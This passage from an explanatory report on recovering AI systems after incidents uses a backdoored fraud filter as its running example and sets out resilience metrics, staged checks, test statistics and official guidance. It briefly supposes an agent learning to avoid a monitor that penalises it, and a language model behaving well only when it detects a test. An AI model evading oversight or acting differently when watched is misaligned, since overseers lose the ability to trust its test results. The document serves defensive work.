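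The formula counts only shortfalls. If the company also counted days above the level as negative loss, the 92% column would fall from 120 to 86 by day 74 and reach zero about a month later, even though good weeks in March do not repay the victims of fraud in January.

The area also doesn't show how deep the drop was. Two days with no screening would produce an area of 190 units at the 95% level, almost the same as the slow attack, but thieves would soon notice and send far more frauds. The company therefore needs a minimum level as well as a limit on the total area. It should also draw separate curves for each customer group and for suspicious merchant codes, because a backdoor that always works barely moves the overall curve.

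### Returning and staying recovered

Bruneau's curve ends at t₁, but a learning system can meet its target and then fail again after an update. *An STL-Based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hongkai Chen et al., 2022) addresses this kind of relapse. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for writing exact conditions on measurements that change over time.

Let φ be the condition that the filter meets all its weekly performance limits. Chen and co-authors define resilience with two time limits, α and β:

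¬φ U[0, α] G[0, β) φ

The symbol ¬ means "not", U means "until" and G means "always". The formula means that the system may violate φ until some moment no later than α, and from that moment φ must hold without interruption for a period β. Here, recoverability means returning by the deadline, and durability means staying recovered for the required period.

They also measure by how much a system meets or misses each limit. If it returns after r days and then stays within its limits for d days, the margins are α − r and d − β. With α = 14 and β = 30, three invented repairs compare as follows:

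| Repair | Returns after | Then holds for | Recoverability margin | Durability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 days | 10 days | +12 | −20 |
| B | 20 days | 60 days | −6 | +30 |
| C | 9 days | 45 days | +5 | +15 |

Only C meets both limits. A company that recorded only the time to recovery would choose A, and one that added the two margins would rank B above C. Chen and co-authors avoid both mistakes by keeping the numbers separate.

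For a learning system, the company has to choose β with updates in mind. In thirty days, the fraud filter updates thirty times and could relearn the bad behaviour each time. Cursor's coding model, with a new version every five hours, would go through thirty updates in just over six days. That might be long enough to test the updates, but it would give users little time to report rare problems. A target could therefore require both a minimum number of updates and a minimum number of days.

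Chance can also make a healthy filter appear to relapse. If a filter's true catch rate is 92% and it meets 110 frauds a day, its measured rate will fall below 90% on about one day in six, and it has less than a 1% chance of staying at or above 90% every day for thirty days. The weekly rate, based on 770 frauds, falls below 90% only about 2% of the time, so the example target uses weekly figures.

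### The checks, from files to customers

The cheapest checks come first, and the filter decides customers' payments only after it has passed the ones that put nobody at risk.

**File integrity.** When the company saves a snapshot, it records a checksum for every file and keeps the list where the training job can't change it. Before loading the snapshot, the engineers check the files against the list and confirm that they all come from the same night. Matching files may still have been poisoned before the company saved them, so NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) also advises testing backups of models and datasets for poisoning or drift.

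**Performance.** The engineers test the filter on recent payments that they didn't use for training or the repair, and count the results separately for each customer group. They need enough payments in each group to tell whether the filter meets its limit. If it blocks 10 of 1,000 honest payments from customers with short card histories, the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.5% to 1.8%, so they can't confirm that it is within the 1.5% limit. With 40 blocked out of 4,000, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.4%, so the company needs about four days of payments from this group.

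**Comparison with a clean reference.** Suppose the company has several clean replays of the filter, and any two of them disagree on 40 to 60 of 10,000 payments. A repaired filter that disagrees with them on 55 is within the normal range. If it disagrees on 300, the engineers should look for what those payments have in common. If a reference is too expensive to produce, the sign-off should record that this check is missing.

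For the trigger test, the engineers take known frauds, change the merchant code, hour or amount, and check whether the filter approves many more of them. For the relearning test, they train an isolated copy of the filter for one more night with a few poisoned examples, as in the earlier comparison with clean filters, and then delete the copy.

The engineers doing the repair shouldn't see all of these tests, so a colleague can hold some back for the final check. If the engineers keep retraining the filter until it passes, they have fitted it to the tests, and a pass is then little evidence that it works on other inputs. According to National Law Review, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a related precaution, "training-safe recovery", for agents that misbehave during training. The repair should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect.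 For example, an agent that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it might learn to avoid the monitor.

For agents, operators also have to test the safeguards around the model. The three agencies want operators to confirm before a restart that the monitors, logs, network limits, permission limits and shutdown controls all work. Operators should also check that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying its record.

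In a **limited release**, the repaired filter might decide 5% of payments, or 500 a day, while the existing arrangement handles the rest. If the company chooses the 5% at random, it can compare the two groups over the same days. Collecting 3,000 decisions at this rate takes six days, which fits within the 14 days of the example target but leaves little time for a second attempt.

**Continued monitoring.** Full release begins the durability period. The company should decide in advance what would reopen the incident, such as two bad weeks in a row or a single rise in approvals for one merchant code. It should also keep a tested fallback version ready. The company can't close the incident on the thirtieth day, because it must first receive most of the banks' fraud confirmations for those thirty days.

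If the filter fails a check, the engineers repair it and rerun the checks from the beginning, because fixing one problem may cause another.

### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Some failures should never happen. For the filter, one would be approving a blatant fraud that every clean reference filter blocks. Suppose the company runs n tests of this kind and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a result is

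(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p for which this chance is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

| Tests without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Passing all 3,000 tests supports an upper limit of 0.1% on the filter's failure rate, because a filter with a failure rate of 0.1% or more would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the filter is safe, because that also depends on how likely a good repair was before testing.

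If one test fails, the company would need about 4,750 tests in total, with no further failures, to support the same limit of 0.1%. The evidence also has to include any failed runs. A filter with a true failure rate of 0.1% has about a one in twenty chance of passing all 3,000 tests, so if the company could discard failed runs and try again, it would have a 40% chance of at least one perfect run in ten attempts.

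The tests also have to be independent. If the engineers make 3,000 tests by slightly changing 30 old frauds, a filter that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others too. In the worst case, the company has only 30 independent tests, so the upper limit is about 10%.

Even 3,000 independent tests give little evidence about whether a hidden trigger remains. Suppose the filter handles 5,000 merchant codes at 24 hours of the day, which makes 120,000 combinations, and only one of them triggers the backdoor. A test of 3,000 different combinations has a 2.5% chance of including that one. The limit of 0.1% would still be correct, because the filter fails on less than 0.001% of the combinations. But the fraudsters know which combination to use, and they would succeed every time. The rule of three applies to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests, and an attacker instead chooses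 inputs that make the filter fail. Trigger searches and a trustworthy replay are better evidence than more random tests, though the earlier results on backdoor scanning show that searches can also miss triggers.

The calculation also fails if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. A language model might follow its rules only because a task looks artificial. Three thousand passes would then put an upper limit on its failure rate in tests but not in real use. The fraud filter can't detect a test, but it could still treat test payments differently if they all came from the same dummy account. Using copies of real payments reduces this problem, and the limited release and later monitoring provide evidence from real use.

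### What official texts require

In the Recover part of NIST's draft, Megas and colleagues describe three levels of difficulty. In simple cases, operators may only need to restore data, update software or change credentials. Harder cases may require a rollback to an older version, and the hardest may require retraining the model completely. They say operators should define in advance what triggers a rollback and use criteria to declare the end of recovery, but they don't suggest any criteria.

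The NIST draft gives separate advice for protecting AI systems, for using AI in cyber defence and for resisting attacks that use AI. Oddly, only the advice on cyber defence includes checking a restored model for residual poisoning and confirming its accuracy and false alarm rate before declaring normal service. For protecting AI systems in general, the corresponding entry is "Standard cybersecurity practices apply." A payments filter probably falls under this general advice, but a poisoned filter can pass a standard integrity check, so the company should follow the stricter cyber defence advice. NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026, but the December 2025 version still appears to be the latest.

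The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are stricter about restarts but cover a narrower kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. The agencies count the effects of a planted backdoor or of malicious instructions hidden in a prompt as instructed, so the practices don't cover incidents caused primarily by those effects. The definition covers OpenAI's July breach but not the poisoning of the fraud filter. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence" in the practices' title is the Trump administration's term for AI.

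NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces plans to update the agency's general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents. MeriTalk reports that one part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

All of these US texts are voluntary or still in draft. Banks already answer to examiners. The OCC's framework includes fraud detection, and it includes questions about how a bank would detect, contain, recover from and remediate a failure while keeping critical services running. But it is mainly for generative and agentic systems, and a conventional fraud model comes under the OCC's separate principles for managing model risk.

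Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. Developers of systems that keep learning must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Where appropriate, they also need measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning. The article doesn't specify a recovery time or which state to restore.

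An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The duties may not apply to the payments company at all, because the Act's high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

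The US Food and Drug Administration has a procedure that comes closer to a written recovery target. A manufacturer of a medical device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The procedure is meant for planned updates, but a manufacturer could try to include retraining on cleaned data after a poisoning, along with the tests the new version must pass. A repair outside the plan might need a new application, which would make a changed system slower to bring back than a restored one.

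In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases, which are common in industries such as nuclear power and rail. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It goes further than a list of passed tests because its writers have to explain why those tests would have revealed a problem. For the fraud filter, the claim that no backdoor remains might rest on a clean replay from day 40, which rests on the evidence that the attack began on day 41. A reviewer can see that the claim fails if that date is wrong. But a company that wants its filter back in service can write a persuasive argument for a bad repair, so the reviewer should be independent.

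### Few proposed safeguards deal with recovery

Companies that want to write a recovery plan for an AI agent will find little research to draw on. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, reviewed 98 sources on malicious attacks against agents, published up to July 2026, and sorted the safeguards they found by purpose:

| Purpose of the safeguard | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
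| Prevent an attack | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detect it | 141 | 31.2% |
| Contain its effects | 48 | 10.6% |
| Correct the damaged state | 14 | 3.1% |
| Support recovery after the incident | 2 | 0.4% |

Counting only the last row would make recovery look more neglected than it is, because Truong-Le and colleagues class memory clean-up, rollback of software dependencies and replacement of a compromised agent as corrections. Their recovery category includes logs, notifying people downstream and response procedures. The two rows together contain 16 of the 452 safeguards, or 3.5%.

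The exact split is uncertain because the two people who sorted the safeguards agreed on a safeguard's purpose in only 69% of the cases they compared (a kappa of 0.41) before settling their differences. But moving a few safeguards between rows wouldn't change the overall pattern.

Much of what researchers have proposed is also untested. The sources linked safeguards to particular attacks in 660 cases but tested only 278 of them, and the reviewers rated the protection as strong in 32. A company that plans to use one of these methods for recovery should therefore try it on a deliberately damaged copy of its own system before having to rely on it.
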